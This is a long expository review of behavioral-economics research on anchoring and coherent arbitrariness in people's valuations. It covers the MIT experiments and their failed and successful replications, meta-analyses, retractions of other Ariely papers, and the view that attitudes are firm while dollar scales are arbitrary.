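Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, tested how long a first price affects later valuations. Students considered buying six goods, such as a cordless mouse and a restaurant dinner, at a randomly drawn price, and then stated the most they would pay. Each additional dollar in the random price raised the amount they stated by 24 cents on average. Eight weeks later, the effect was still 14 cents, with most of the decline coming in the first week.

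Remembering the random price does not seem to have caused the effect. At the end, 41 students recalled their price correctly and 105 did not, and the effect was no stronger among the 41.

In a second study, 628 people recruited online answered the yes-or-no question. Some stated their prices right afterward, and others stated none until a week later. The anchor's effect in the second week was equally strong in both groups, so the effect can last without an earlier stated price to be consistent with. This is compatible with the 2003 hypothesis that the yes-or-no answer is already a precedent, since everyone had given one.

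Another result from the same study fits this view less well. Some people contradicted their own yes or no, for instance by agreeing to buy a good for 30 dollars and then offering at most 20. If anchors work by setting a precedent that people respect, the anchor should have affected these people less. It affected them more, clearly on the first day and less certainly a week later. Yoon and Fong suggest that these people were less sure what the goods were worth to them and therefore easier to influence. They also explain lasting effects differently, proposing that considering a price makes people think of reasons to buy at that price, and that these reasons stay with them.

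The students in Experiment 5 may have contradicted themselves too. More than half of those who considered 10 cents said they would hear the noise again for that amount, yet the group then asked for 33.5 cents on average. If everyone who said yes had then asked for no more than 10 cents, the others would have had to ask for more than 60 cents on average.

In a third study by Yoon and Fong, low and medium anchors had stable effects, but high ones did not. A week after considering a high random price, people offered no more on average than people who had never considered one. A first answer therefore seems able to have a lasting effect, but only part of the original effect lasts, and little of it may last when the anchor is high.

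Choices without prices give better evidence that a precedent itself can change what people prefer. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, describe an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, and most people didn't notice. When they saw the same pairs again, they repeated their original choice 93 percent of the time if there had been no swap, but only 56 percent of the time if there had. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so believing that they had chosen the other face removed most of the original consistency.

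The swap also avoids a flaw in older studies of how choosing affects liking, which often dropped people whose choice disagreed with their earlier ratings. This removed many people with weak preferences and made choices look more influential than they were. In the face experiment, the experimenter supplied the false precedent. Johansson and colleagues caution that arbitrary influences of the kind Ariely and colleagues studied might have "fizzled" if people had cared more about the things they were pricing.

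### Paying to hear poetry, or getting paid for it

If people construct their prices, they might also construct the judgment that something is worth having at all. In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer presents the chore of whitewashing a fence as a privilege, and his friends pay him for a turn. Ariely and colleagues tried something similar with readings from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*.

In one experiment, 146 students at Berkeley learned that Ariely, their professor, would read poetry for 15 minutes the following week. About half answered whether they would hypothetically pay 2 dollars to attend, and the others answered whether they would attend if they received 2 dollars. In the first group, 3 percent said they would pay, while 59 percent of the second group said they would attend for the money. All the students then learned that the reading was free and could ask for an email with the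 time and place. The email was requested by 35 percent of those who had considered paying, compared with 8 percent of those who had considered receiving money.

Students' consistency with their own answers explains only part of this difference. The 41 percent who would not come for 2 dollars could hardly want to come for nothing. But the other 59 percent could have agreed to come for free without contradicting themselves, and at most about one in seven of them asked for the email. In the group asked to pay, refusing to pay 2 dollars didn't rule out coming for free either, and more than a third were interested. Students seem to have inferred from the question whether a poetry reading was something one pays for or gets paid for, which is a broader idea than imprinting by a first choice.

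A second study, at MIT, tested whether orderly prices would follow. Students who had considered paying 10 dollars for ten minutes of poetry offered more for longer readings, and students who had considered receiving 10 dollars asked for more for longer readings. Prices were orderly in both groups, but the follow-up questions also asked the first group what it would pay and the second what it would accept, which made it easy for students to answer as if the poetry were good or bad, whatever they thought of it.

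The third study fixed this problem. Eighty-one students heard their professor read for a minute. Those whose social security number ended in an odd digit were then asked whether they would attend a reading if paid that many dollars, and those with an even digit were asked whether they would pay that many dollars to attend. Both questions were on the same page, so everyone could see that the digit determined which one they answered. All the students then filled in the same list of prices, which ran from being paid 10 dollars to paying 10 dollars. Nine percent of the odd group would attend for free, compared with 49 percent of the even group.

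The students probably learned nothing about the poetry from whether their digit was odd or even, especially after hearing some of it. Even so, both groups on average wanted to be paid to attend, $4.46 in the odd group and $1.13 in the even group, so the question didn't turn a bad experience into a good one for the typical student. It did change whether a large minority would pay or wanted to be paid, in a case that Ariely and colleagues had picked because it was ambiguous. The size of the digit had no effect on these values, although on the original hypothesis a student who had considered $9 should have had a different precedent from one who had considered $1.

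### Differences people notice

Precedents can keep answers orderly only if people notice how a new question relates to an old one. Contingent valuation surveys, which ask people how much they would pay for a public benefit such as cleaner water, provide evidence of this. Ariely and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Kahneman and Knetsch in which people's willingness to pay for cleaning one polluted lake in Ontario was statistically indistinguishable from their willingness to pay for cleaning all the polluted lakes there. This pattern, called scope insensitivity, is most pronounced when different people value the small and the large benefit. When one person values both, she usually offers clearly more for the larger.

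Researchers still disagree about how common scope insensitivity is. Critics of these surveys had claimed that few tests besides their own used separate groups of people, and *Contingent Valuation Surveys* replies that over 30 do. Lopes supports an emerging view that a survey can be valid even if it shows no statistically significant sensitivity to scope.

Imprinting requires only that people be more sensitive to quantity when they can compare amounts, not that they be completely insensitive otherwise. People in Frederick and Fischhoff's grocery study were more sensitive when they could compare, even for toilet paper, where the number of rolls is easy to understand without help. Frederick and Fischhoff also expected that people in valuation studies generally would respond to where a quantity lies within the range a study covers, and hardly at all to which range that is.

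Comparing options can reverse which one people prefer. Ariely and colleagues describe a study with two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately favored the first, while people who saw both favored the second, presumably because they could tell that 5,000 jobs was a lot.

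People value avoiding pain in a similar way. In experiments reported by Johansson and colleagues, people consistently paid more to avoid the worse of two pains. But they might pay 20 pence to avoid one pain and 40 pence to avoid the same pain a few minutes later, when the other pain or the money available had changed. In 1834, the economist John Rae expected something similar with taxes. He thought a sudden duty on a particular wine might stop people from drinking it, but they would put up with the same duty if it rose slowly.

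Noticing a difference can also make people respond to it less. Ariely and colleagues point out that in studies of discrimination, someone who sees the same résumé under a Black and a white name will probably realize what the researcher is testing and try to treat both alike. People who see only one of the two get no such warning. Whether noticing a difference increases or reduces their response, people follow a rule of consistency when the comparison makes it obvious, and a between-subjects experiment removes the comparison.

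It is less clear which choices count as the same kind. Adults have bought thousands of things. If every purchase set a precedent for the value of pleasure and discomfort in general, they should have had enough precedents to price an unpleasant noise before they entered the laboratory. So each precedent must apply to a fairly narrow range of choices. But in Experiment 5, the first price carried over from one kind of sound to another, so the range can't be very narrow. Ariely and colleagues don't specify how similar two choices must be for one to set a precedent for the other. Without a rule for that, one can explain a strong anchoring effect by saying that people had few relevant precedents and a weak one by saying that they had many, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

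### Consistency without a prior preference

Someone who remembers all her choices can look consistent even if she had no preferences to begin with. Suppose a shopper is indifferent between tea, coffee and cocoa but wants to be consistent. Offered tea or coffee, she tosses a coin and takes tea. Offered coffee or cocoa, she tosses again and takes coffee. Offered tea or cocoa, she takes tea without tossing, because she has already put tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa. From then on she gives the same three answers every time, and her choices are transitive.

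With different tosses, she could have ended up with any of the other five rankings and followed it just as consistently. An economist who saw only her choices would conclude that she had consistent preferences and liked tea. Ariely and colleagues make this point generally: a person who remembered every earlier choice and accepted transitivity would never violate it, but her choices still wouldn't show that she had the preferences beforehand.

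The economist can't tell her apart from someone who always liked tea best without knowing what she would have chosen after different tosses. He can't make her forget her earlier choices, as an experimenter in effect can with a language model by starting a fresh context. He can only look at shoppers with other histories, or at first choices, which have no precedent to follow. First answers in the laboratory do show some order. People who began with the 600-second sound asked for more money than people who began with the 100-second one, and people who priced only the larger amount of tuna or toilet paper offered more than people who priced only the smaller. Memory of an earlier price can't explain those differences, but they are much smaller than when people can compare amounts.

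## The view that preferences are mostly stable and anchoring is weak

The strength of anchoring matters to economists because they judge many policies by what people would pay for the results, which makes sense only if the amounts reflect what people want. Ariely and colleagues concluded that their experiments challenge this premise, and several prominent economists cited the results when they proposed new ways of measuring welfare. Maniadis and colleagues note that US agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of every proposed rule with an annual effect of $100 million or more, often with figures from surveys or experiments. Such figures are a poor guide to policy if an irrelevant number can triple them.

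Defenders of the standard theory usually grant that anchors can affect the prices people put on unfamiliar goods. But they can argue, as Fudenberg and colleagues note, that people with enough experience have fairly fixed preferences for ordinary goods. A student who has never owned a trackball may rely on whatever number is in front of her, but she has bought chocolate hundreds of times. On this view, anchors should matter little for ordinary goods and hardly at all for things people know well. Economists also tend to expect anchoring effects to shrink when real money is at stake.

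### Four experiments at UCLA

Fudenberg and colleagues tested this with students in a UCLA laboratory between 2008 and 2011. Each student generated a random number from 0 to 99 on a computer, said whether she would trade at that price, and then named her own price. Few undergraduates still knew what a trackball was and many were too young to buy wine, so the experimenters used goods such as a cordless keyboard, a financial calculator and a box of chocolates. In each session of about 27 students, they drew three who had to trade for real, so the chance that any one price would count was about as small as in the MIT classroom.

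The table compares the four experiments with the original one. The last column shows the average price in the highest fifth of anchors divided by the average in the lowest fifth. Most of these ratios were calculated for this report from the group averages.

| What students priced | People | Correlation of price with anchor | Highest fifth ÷ lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six goods, buying (MIT, original) | 55 | 0.32 to 0.52 | 2.2 to 3.5 |
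| Six goods, selling | 79 | −0.11 to 0.21 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Six goods, buying | 78 | −0.08 to −0.01 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Six goods, selling, with no explanation of the Becker procedure | 79 | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Six lotteries, selling | 108 | −0.08 to 0.08 | 1.0 to 1.4 |

Only two of the 18 correlations for goods were statistically significant, and neither held up. The calculator's price tripled from the lowest fifth to the highest in the first selling experiment, but it fell by a third when other students were buying. The manuscript also seems to contain a copying error, because two goods in the buying experiment have exactly the same correlations as their counterparts in the first selling experiment. The group averages show no consistent effect on buyers either way.

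Fudenberg and colleagues still think anchoring is real but small. They point out that in the first selling experiment, the fifth of students with the highest anchors asked for more than the fifth with the lowest for all six goods, which would be unlikely if anchors had no effect. But the six comparisons aren't independent, because the same students priced all six goods. The six correlations from MIT have the same problem.

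The experiments were also too small to rule out a modest effect. With 79 people and an observed correlation of zero, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about −0.22 to 0.22. The results are therefore strong evidence against correlations as large as the 0.52 for the keyboard at MIT, but experiments of this size would often miss a true correlation of 0.2.

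Students could also have cheated by pressing a key again to get a new number. Sellers would profit from a higher number if their yes-or-no answer counted for money. One student complained that others were cheating. Fudenberg and colleagues repeated the analysis without the most suspicious cases and got similar results.

The lotteries gave the clearest null result, but they were easy to price. One offered an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, and the median student in four of the five anchor groups asked for exactly 50 dollars, the average payout, which anyone can work out mentally. The experimenters had also suggested starting at 100 dollars and going down in steps of five until the money seemed just as good as keeping the lottery, so all the students had the same second number to start from.

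In 1999, Chapman and Johnson used a hypothetical lottery with a 17 percent chance of 287 dollars and an 83 percent chance of 18.50 dollars. They found a correlation of 0.45 between the price people put on it and an anchor taken from their social security numbers. Fudenberg and colleagues accept that they may have found less anchoring because their lotteries were simpler. Their result shows that people can resist an anchor when they have another way to work out a number, but not that people have a settled taste for risk, since calculating an average payout doesn't require one.

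### Other goods and other buyers

Several other teams found weaker anchoring than the MIT experiments had, or none. Fudenberg and colleagues report that Simonson and Drolet (2004) used social security digits as anchors for four common products and found a moderate effect on buyers and none on sellers. Bergman and colleagues (2010) copied the MIT design with six goods and found a smaller effect than the original. Alevy and colleagues had people price peanuts and collectible sports cards outside the laboratory and found no effect. Tufano tried to anchor the payment people would accept to drink a bad-tasting liquid, also without success.

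The liquid seems very similar to the noise, since both are simple unpleasant experiences that people don't normally buy or sell. But Tufano had people say yes or no to each price on a list, so they considered many numbers besides the anchor, and any of these could have influenced their answers.

Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) showed participants an obviously random price and found no effect on how a large sample valued wine. This result challenges the 2003 account more than another null result from a small group would, because wine was one of the goods whose price had tripled at MIT and a large sample is less likely to miss an effect.

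At least one independent team, Yoon and Fong, found an effect on ordinary goods about as large as the original, measured by how much valuations rose with the random price. Their figure was 24 cents per dollar, compared with about 22 cents in the MIT classroom.

### The dispute over the repeated noise experiment

Maniadis and colleagues repeated Experiment 2, which used a 30-second scream. They played the original sound to 116 students at the University of Bologna and kept the design, with anchors of 10 and 50 euro cents.

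Students asked for 19.60 cents on average after the low anchor, 22.76 with no anchor and 25.20 after the high one. The gap between the two anchor groups was 28.57 percent, compared with about 50 percent at MIT. If the anchor had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.253). The anchoring index was 0.14, down from 0.49 at MIT. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations, while Maniadis and colleagues put the original at about 0.94.

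Even the small gap depended on how they treated high answers. Like Ariely and colleagues, they counted every answer above 100 cents as 101. Without this cap, the low-anchor group asked for slightly more than the high-anchor group, 27.92 cents against 27.81. The cap is reasonable, since the random prices again stopped at 100 cents, but the effect is fragile because a few extreme answers can remove it.

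Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson soon replied on their blog, Data Colada. They argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013) that the Bologna results were entirely consistent with the original. The confidence interval included zero, but it also included effects of up to 0.64 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call fairly large. The experiment was therefore not a failed replication, because it couldn't distinguish between no effect and a sizable one.

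They also explained why the experiment was so imprecise. Nearly half of the answers in Bologna were 10 cents or less. If an anchor doubles the amount someone wants from 3 cents to 6, she may round both to 5, which hides the effect. Answers that low also can't fall much further.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the effect is measured in cents or in percent. The confidence interval for the gap in Bologna runs from about −4 to 15 cents. The original gap of 19.78 cents lies outside it, so in cents the rerun found a smaller effect. But Bologna students asked for about half as much money overall, and 15 cents is 78 percent of what the low-anchor group asked for. In percent, the interval easily includes the original gap. Percentages seem the better measure if anchors change prices proportionally, as they roughly did within the pairs of similar goods at MIT.

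The effect of the sound's length was also smaller in Bologna. Lengthening it from 10 to 60 seconds raised the price by 134 percent in the original experiment and by 84 percent in Bologna. In both experiments, as both sides noticed, the anchor's effect was a little over a third as large as the effect of length. So the Bologna students may have responded less to everything, including things that plainly should matter to them. That would make the smaller anchoring effect less surprising, but the result would still be uncertain.

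Maniadis and colleagues had a broader argument that didn't depend on Bologna. A statistically significant result is more likely to be false if the claim was improbable to begin with. Let the prior be the probability that a claim is true before anyone tests it, and power the probability that an experiment detects the effect if there is one. With the usual significance level of 5 percent,

> chance that a significant finding is true = (power × prior) ÷ (power × prior + 0.05 × (1 − prior))

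For a surprising claim with a prior of 10 percent and an experiment with 80 percent power, this gives a chance of 0.08 ÷ 0.125, or 64 percent, that the claim is true. If ten teams test the same claim and people learn only that at least one succeeded, the chance drops to 22 percent. Two successful replications then raise it to 91 percent.

Anchoring was already a fairly plausible hypothesis in 2003, because researchers had shown well before then that anchors move both valuations and guesses about facts. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that the effect on prices is zero. It is more useful as a warning that the effect may be smaller than reported, because small experiments that get noticed for striking results tend to overestimate effects. Maniadis and colleagues themselves conclude that anchors affect valuations and that the size of the effect is still an open question.

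Researchers can exaggerate an effect by running many studies and publishing only the successes. Uri and colleagues tested for this in the five 2003 experiments on prices. If the effect didn't exist, many of the published p-values should be only just under 0.05. Four were below 0.01 and the fifth was below 0.02, so selective publication is an unlikely explanation for the results. The test assumes that the data are genuine.

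They also mentioned some successful repetitions of the first experiment. Simonsohn ran it every year as an online survey in his class, most recently using a ticket to see the comedian Jerry Seinfeld, but his students weren't buying anything. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka had found the effect with real decisions.

### Random digits and informative prices

Some of these conflicts may come from treating all anchors alike. Suppose a shopper hears that a stranger paid 60 dollars for a bottle of wine. That is evidence that the wine is good, since people rarely pay that much for bad wine, and she may also think she could resell it. If she then offers more than she would have after hearing 15 dollars, she may have stable preferences and just different information about the wine. Sher, McKenzie and colleagues argue that some effects of context on people's choices are reasonable responses to this kind of information.

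A random number contains no information about a wine, so if it changes what a buyer will pay, the change reflects neither her tastes nor the wine itself. Testing whether the level of valuations is arbitrary therefore requires numbers that are random and that people know to be random. Experiments with informative numbers can show only that sellers influence buyers, which economists already accept.

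*Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, pools the results of 53 studies of willingness to pay and willingness to accept from 24 articles. It sorts the studies by where the anchor came from, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka had already combined earlier data with new replications in 2019.

| Anchor | Studies | Average correlation with price | 95 percent interval |
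|---|---|---|---|
| Openly random, such as social security digits | 23 | 0.205 | 0.136 to 0.272 |
| Given without explanation, such as 10 or 50 cents | 20 | 0.275 | 0.101 to 0.433 |
| Related to the good, such as another buyer's price | 10 | 0.415 | 0.328 to 0.495 |

Correlations were thus about twice as high for anchors that might carry information as for random ones, as one would expect if people respond partly to the information in a number. The two kinds of anchor were compared across studies that also differed in their goods and participants, but the pattern remained when Li and colleagues took several such differences into account.

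The random anchors still had an effect. Their average correlation with prices was 0.205, and it would be zero if preferences were completely settled. The random number therefore accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in prices between people, compared with 10 to 27 percent in the MIT classroom. If the standard deviation of prices in a group were 20 dollars, people with digits from 50 to 99 would offer about 7 dollars more on average than people with digits from 00 to 49.

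A weak response to random numbers doesn't prove that people had a price in mind, though. Someone with no idea what a bottle is worth to her might ignore her own social security number because it is obviously meaningless, yet readily accept the first price a shop suggests. So although random numbers are the fairest way to test whether something irrelevant can shift a valuation, they may reveal little about how firmly the valuation was fixed.

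### What the pooled studies say about size and money

Across all 53 studies, the average correlation was 0.267 (confidence interval 0.194 to 0.338). Li and colleagues call this a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had suggested, and found that reported effects became weaker over the years. When a participant considered several anchors in a row, the researchers tried to use only the first anchor and the first price, so that earlier answers couldn't affect the result.

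The average may still be too high. Small studies with small effects seem to be missing from the literature, which would happen if researchers didn't publish disappointing results. A formal test found no significant sign of this bias, and Li and colleagues tentatively conclude that it isn't a major problem, but they say they may have overestimated the effect.

The results also vary a great deal between studies. Li and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Researchers therefore can't use the average of 0.267 to predict the result of the next experiment, which could reasonably find almost no effect or one close to the original.

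*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis published in *Management Science*, covers anchoring in general, not only in prices. It includes 2,601 effects, 1,280 of which compare a high anchor with a low one. In those comparisons, judgments differed by an average of 0.825 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). The published abstract reports extensive publication bias but describes the effect as still large after correction.

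The average correlation from Li and colleagues corresponds very roughly to an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, and their correlation for random anchors to 0.42. So anchors seem to move prices less than they move judgments in general. This partly supports the economists' claim, since people do appear to know more about what they want than about factual questions such as how many United Nations members are African.

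*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports "reduced (or null) effects" for random numbers and when participants had incentives. Both findings favour the view that preferences are mostly stable. The effect was weakest in the conditions that matter most for economics, although the average of 0.825 can be cited as evidence that large anchoring effects are everywhere.

The evidence on incentives is less settled than the evidence on random numbers. In the studies that Li and colleagues collected, the average correlation was 0.307 when nothing was at stake, 0.240 when an answer had some chance of counting, and 0.163 when every participant had at least one decision that counted. This decline is consistent with what economists would predict, but only eight studies belong to the last group, and incentives made no clear difference once Li and colleagues accounted for the type of anchor and other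 features.

*50 Years of Anchoring*, the preprint of the larger meta-analysis, includes a new experiment with 1,968 people in which incentives didn't change the anchoring effect, although studies with incentives had found weaker effects in the pooled literature. Studies that pay people may differ from other studies in many other ways, which a single experiment can hold constant. This result also suggests that real money may protect people from anchors less than the pooled averages indicate.

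The laboratory setting doesn't seem to produce the effect either. The average correlation was 0.204 in laboratory studies, 0.305 in classrooms and 0.312 in the field. If anchoring came mainly from bored students in unfamiliar surroundings, one would expect the correlation to be higher in the laboratory than in the field. However, field studies may have used more informative anchors, so these results are only weak evidence on whether experienced buyers are immune to random ones.

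### How the founding data stand

On 2 September 2026, *Psychological Science* retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines and procrastination by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. It was Ariely's second retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). The first was a 2012 paper on dishonesty, retracted over concerns that someone had fabricated data. Journals have also published expressions of concern about two of his other papers, from 2004 and 2008.

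The deadlines paper reported that people do better with evenly spaced deadlines than with a single deadline at the end. Two economists failed to replicate one of its experiments. Uri, Joe and Leif (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, then examined data files for that experiment, which one of the economists had received from Ariely's email account in 2006. In the single-deadline group, 18 of the 20 proofreaders had made exactly the same number of corrections in each of three documents as another proofreader. The participant numbers in each matching pair were ten apart.

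Participants had also estimated how many minutes they spent on each document. People usually round such estimates, and 85 percent did so in the replication. In the original data, only about 12 percent of the estimates were round numbers, roughly what chance would produce. Uri and colleagues concluded that someone had severely tampered with the data or fabricated them. Wertenbroch, who told them he had never had access to the data, asked the journal to retract the paper.

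Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, wrote that he had learned of "serious anomalies" in the data. He said that he could not answer the questions about the experiments from his records or memory, and that he would cooperate with the journal on its review and retraction. In a later video quoted by Retraction Watch, he said that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he was not sure how this had happened.

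None of this concerns the 2003 paper directly. The posts from June 2023 to November 2026 in Data Colada's *Fake data* category deal with other work, and nobody appears to have published evidence that anyone tampered with the anchoring data. The paper had two other authors, Loewenstein and Prelec. Its effects are not implausible on their face. The effect in its Experiment 2 was about 0.94 standard deviations, close to the average in the anchoring literature, whereas the effect in the deadlines experiment was about 2.5 standard deviations, larger than the difference in height between men and women.

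A plausible size doesn't show that data are genuine, however, and some of the data can't be checked. The data from the first experiment still exist. Prelec shared them with Fudenberg and colleagues, and Maniadis and colleagues and Li and colleagues have also had them. The data from Experiment 2 are lost. Another paper's retraction is not evidence that they were false, but it makes lost data harder to take on trust. The test for selective publication can't rule out invented data, which can easily produce very small p-values.

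It therefore seems best to use the 2003 results to define the hypothesis and other researchers' experiments to estimate the size of the effect. Ariely and colleagues contributed only four of the 53 studies that Li and colleagues pooled. Without those four, the remaining studies would still support some effect on prices, but they would not suggest that an irrelevant number routinely triples what people offer.

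### Level without structure

Independent work thus supports a modest effect of irrelevant numbers on the level of people's valuations, often too small for an experiment with 80 people to detect. The effect is smaller than Ariely and colleagues found, but larger than the standard theory allows. The level may also be unstable in other respects. MIT students wanted roughly 40 to 60 US cents for the noise, while Bologna students wanted roughly 20 to 25 euro cents for the same noise, with the same range of random prices. Incomes and habits differ, so this gap needn't be arbitrary, but it is much larger than the gap the anchors produced in Bologna.

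Replications provide far less evidence about structure, meaning how a person's prices relate to one another. Meta-analyses can't supply that evidence because they pool the effect of an anchor on a price, and Li and colleagues deliberately excluded later prices where they could. Simonsohn's survey covered only one ticket, and structure can't be tested with a single price.

Three of the UCLA lotteries offered a 10, 25 or 50 percent chance of 100 dollars, and the other three offered a 50, 75 or 90 percent chance of 60 dollars, with 20 dollars otherwise. In all five anchor groups, students on average asked for more when the chance of the larger prize was higher. As with the noise at MIT, their prices rose less than proportionally. The average price for a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars was only 2.7 times the price for a 10 percent chance.

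These valuations were orderly, but the anchor had not moved their level. They would look the same if the students had ordinary stable preferences or had just done the arithmetic. A replication that finds no shift in level cannot show whether valuations would stay orderly if an anchor did shift them.

The claim that ratios survive a shift still depends mainly on the individual ratios from Experiment 2, whose data are gone. Li and colleagues did obtain the data from Bologna for their meta-analysis. These data include prices from each of 116 people for sounds of three lengths, so researchers could calculate the same ratios from them. This would be a weak test of the original claim because the shift in level was so small, but others could inspect the data.

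## The view that the attitude is firm and only the money scale is arbitrary

The students who priced the scream had just heard it, so they may have known how much they disliked it and still had no idea how many cents that dislike was worth. If so, the anchor affected only how they converted their dislike into money, not the dislike itself.

This view would explain the whole 2003 pattern. People's prices would be orderly because their likes and dislikes are, but their overall level would be arbitrary because people have no fixed rate for converting dislike into dollars. Psychologists had long known of the same combination in judgments unrelated to money.

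### Numbers for loudness

The psychologist Stevens asked people to give tones numbers in proportion to how loud they sounded, so a tone that sounded twice as loud as another should get a number twice as large. In some experiments, he first set a reference number, called the modulus, for instance by telling everyone that a certain tone counted as 100. In others, people chose their own numbers.

When listeners choose their own starting number for rating loudness, their numbers differ greatly, but the ratios agree fairly well. In an invented example, one listener gives three tones the numbers 5, 10 and 20, and another gives them 40, 80 and 160. Both hear each tone as twice as loud as the one before. The second listener's numbers are eight times as large because she started with a bigger number, not because she hears the tones as eight times as loud.

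*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) lists several regularities in such judgments. Perceived loudness grows with roughly the cube root of a sound's physical strength, so a sound eight times as strong seems about twice as loud. The spread of people's answers grows in proportion to the average answer, and a few people give very high numbers. Answers on an ordinary rating scale, such as one from 0 to 6, don't behave this way.

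### Dollars as an expression of attitude

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argue that people do much the same thing when a survey asks what they would pay to protect a species. They use "attitude" more narrowly than philosophers do, to mean a tendency to like or dislike something to some degree. A person can express such an attitude with a frown, a vote, a rating or a sum of money. Money, like the numbers in Stevens's experiments, has a meaningful zero and no upper limit. The survey gives no example of a problem that counts as 50 dollars' worth of concern, so each person has to choose her own modulus.

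Their evidence includes a 1994 study by Kahneman and Ritov with 1,441 visitors to the San Francisco Exploratorium. The visitors judged a selection of 37 public issues, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Some said how much they would pay for a remedy, and others rated their political support for it, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The ranking by average stated payment correlated at 0.76 to 0.84 with the rankings by the other three measures, almost as well as each measure would have correlated with itself in a new sample.

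On this view, an anchor works rather like a modulus. In a 1998 study by Green and colleagues, people offered $20.30 on average to save 50,000 seabirds a year if they had first considered paying $5, and $143.12 if they had first considered $400. But the same study found that anchors also had a large effect on guesses about the height of the tallest redwood. Feet have a fixed length, so the lack of a fixed unit can't fully explain anchoring.

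### Outrage, punishment and dollars

In many civil cases, American juries can express their disapproval of a company by ordering it to pay punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes an experiment on how people arrive at these sums. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each of them ten short descriptions of cases in which a product had injured a customer. There were 28 versions in all, which varied the size of the company and, for some cases, the severity of the injury. Participants were to assume that the company already had to pay $200,000 in compensation.

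In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), one group rated how outrageous a company's behavior was, from 0 to 6. A second group rated how severely the company should be punished, on the same scale, and a third set punitive damages in dollars. People substantially agreed on outrage and punishment, but their dollar awards were much more erratic. Different demographic groups ranked the cases by deserved punishment in almost the same order, with a median correlation of 0.99. Women gave somewhat more severe ratings than men but ranked the cases in the same order.

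The table shows what percentage of the variation in people's answers came from differences between the cases or issues they judged. The rest came from differences between people and from noise. For the last column, the researchers replaced each person's answers with ranks, so that it no longer mattered whether she used high or low numbers.

| Subject | Question | Original answers | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
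| Injury cases | Outrage | 29 | 42 |
| Injury cases | Punishment | 49 | 58 |
| Injury cases | Damages in dollars | 6 | 51 |
| Public issues | Political support | 8 | 26 |
| Public issues | Importance | 16 | 28 |
| Public issues | Expected satisfaction | 12 | 26 |
| Public issues | Willingness to pay | 4 | 23 |

The cases accounted for only 6 percent of the variation in the original dollar awards. This rose to 42 percent when Kahneman and colleagues took logarithms, which makes very large awards count for less, and to 51 percent when they used ranks, more than for the outrage ratings. So the people who set awards distinguished between the cases about as well as the people who gave ratings, but the general size of their awards differed greatly from person to person.

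Part of the contrast in the original answers arises because the rating scale ends at 6, which limits how far people can disagree. Comparing ranks is fairer, and the ranks support the claim that people agreed on the order but lacked a common unit.

The unit matters in practice because courts award damages in dollars rather than ranks. Kahneman and colleagues simulated juries of twelve and found that different juries' awards correlated at only 0.42 across the cases. Other researchers had found that the logarithms of real awards are fairly predictable, but Sunstein and colleagues reply that "defendants and plaintiffs live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". They suggest letting juries decide how severe a punishment should be and judges convert that into money. Exxon funded the study and, as a large company, has an interest in evidence that juries set damages erratically. The researchers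 state that Exxon bears no responsibility for their conclusions.

The dollar amounts weren't entirely arbitrary. People set higher awards against large companies than against small ones, though they didn't rate the outrage or the deserved punishment any higher. This makes sense, because a sum that would ruin a small company may hardly matter to a large one. But the researchers found nothing in people's backgrounds, or in what they considered important about the cases, to explain why some generally set higher awards than others. We would expect this if each person had picked their own modulus, though the researchers could have missed a relevant characteristic.

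### How firm the attitudes are

Agreement about the order of 28 similar cases doesn't show that attitudes are firm in every respect. In a later experiment, 114 people set punitive damages against a company whose faulty safety cap had led to a child's serious injury, a company that had committed fraud, or both. The median award was 2 million dollars among people who judged only the injury case and 5 million among those who judged only the fraud case. Among those who judged both, 75 percent awarded more for the injury, and the medians were 2.5 million for the injury and half a million for the fraud.

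Arbitrary units could explain some of this. The fraud came with 10 million dollars in compensation and the injury with half a million, so people who saw only one case may have started from very different numbers. But Kahneman and colleagues report similar effects on ratings of outrage and punishment, which don't involve dollars. The comparison apparently changed how outrageous the fraud seemed. They conclude that no single order of attitudes holds in every context. The attitudes are firm only while people compare a thing with the same kind of alternatives.

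They also argue that if context changes the dollar amounts people give, this alone shows that the attitude has changed. Dollars, they say, are absolute units like meters, and if a comparison makes people give a different length in meters, they must see the object differently. This argument is hard to reconcile with their claim that people choose their dollar units more or less arbitrarily. If the unit can change, a different price may reflect the same attitude in a new unit, and we need evidence other than the price to tell which has changed.

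### Anchors that distort the scale

In 2012, Frederick and Mochon proposed a theory, which they called scale distortion, of how an anchor could affect only the scale. Someone who has just estimated a raccoon's weight has a small number of pounds in mind. Next to that number, 1,000 pounds seems huge, so she gives a lower figure for a giraffe's weight than she otherwise would. She pictures the same giraffe, but a given number of pounds now seems heavier to her.

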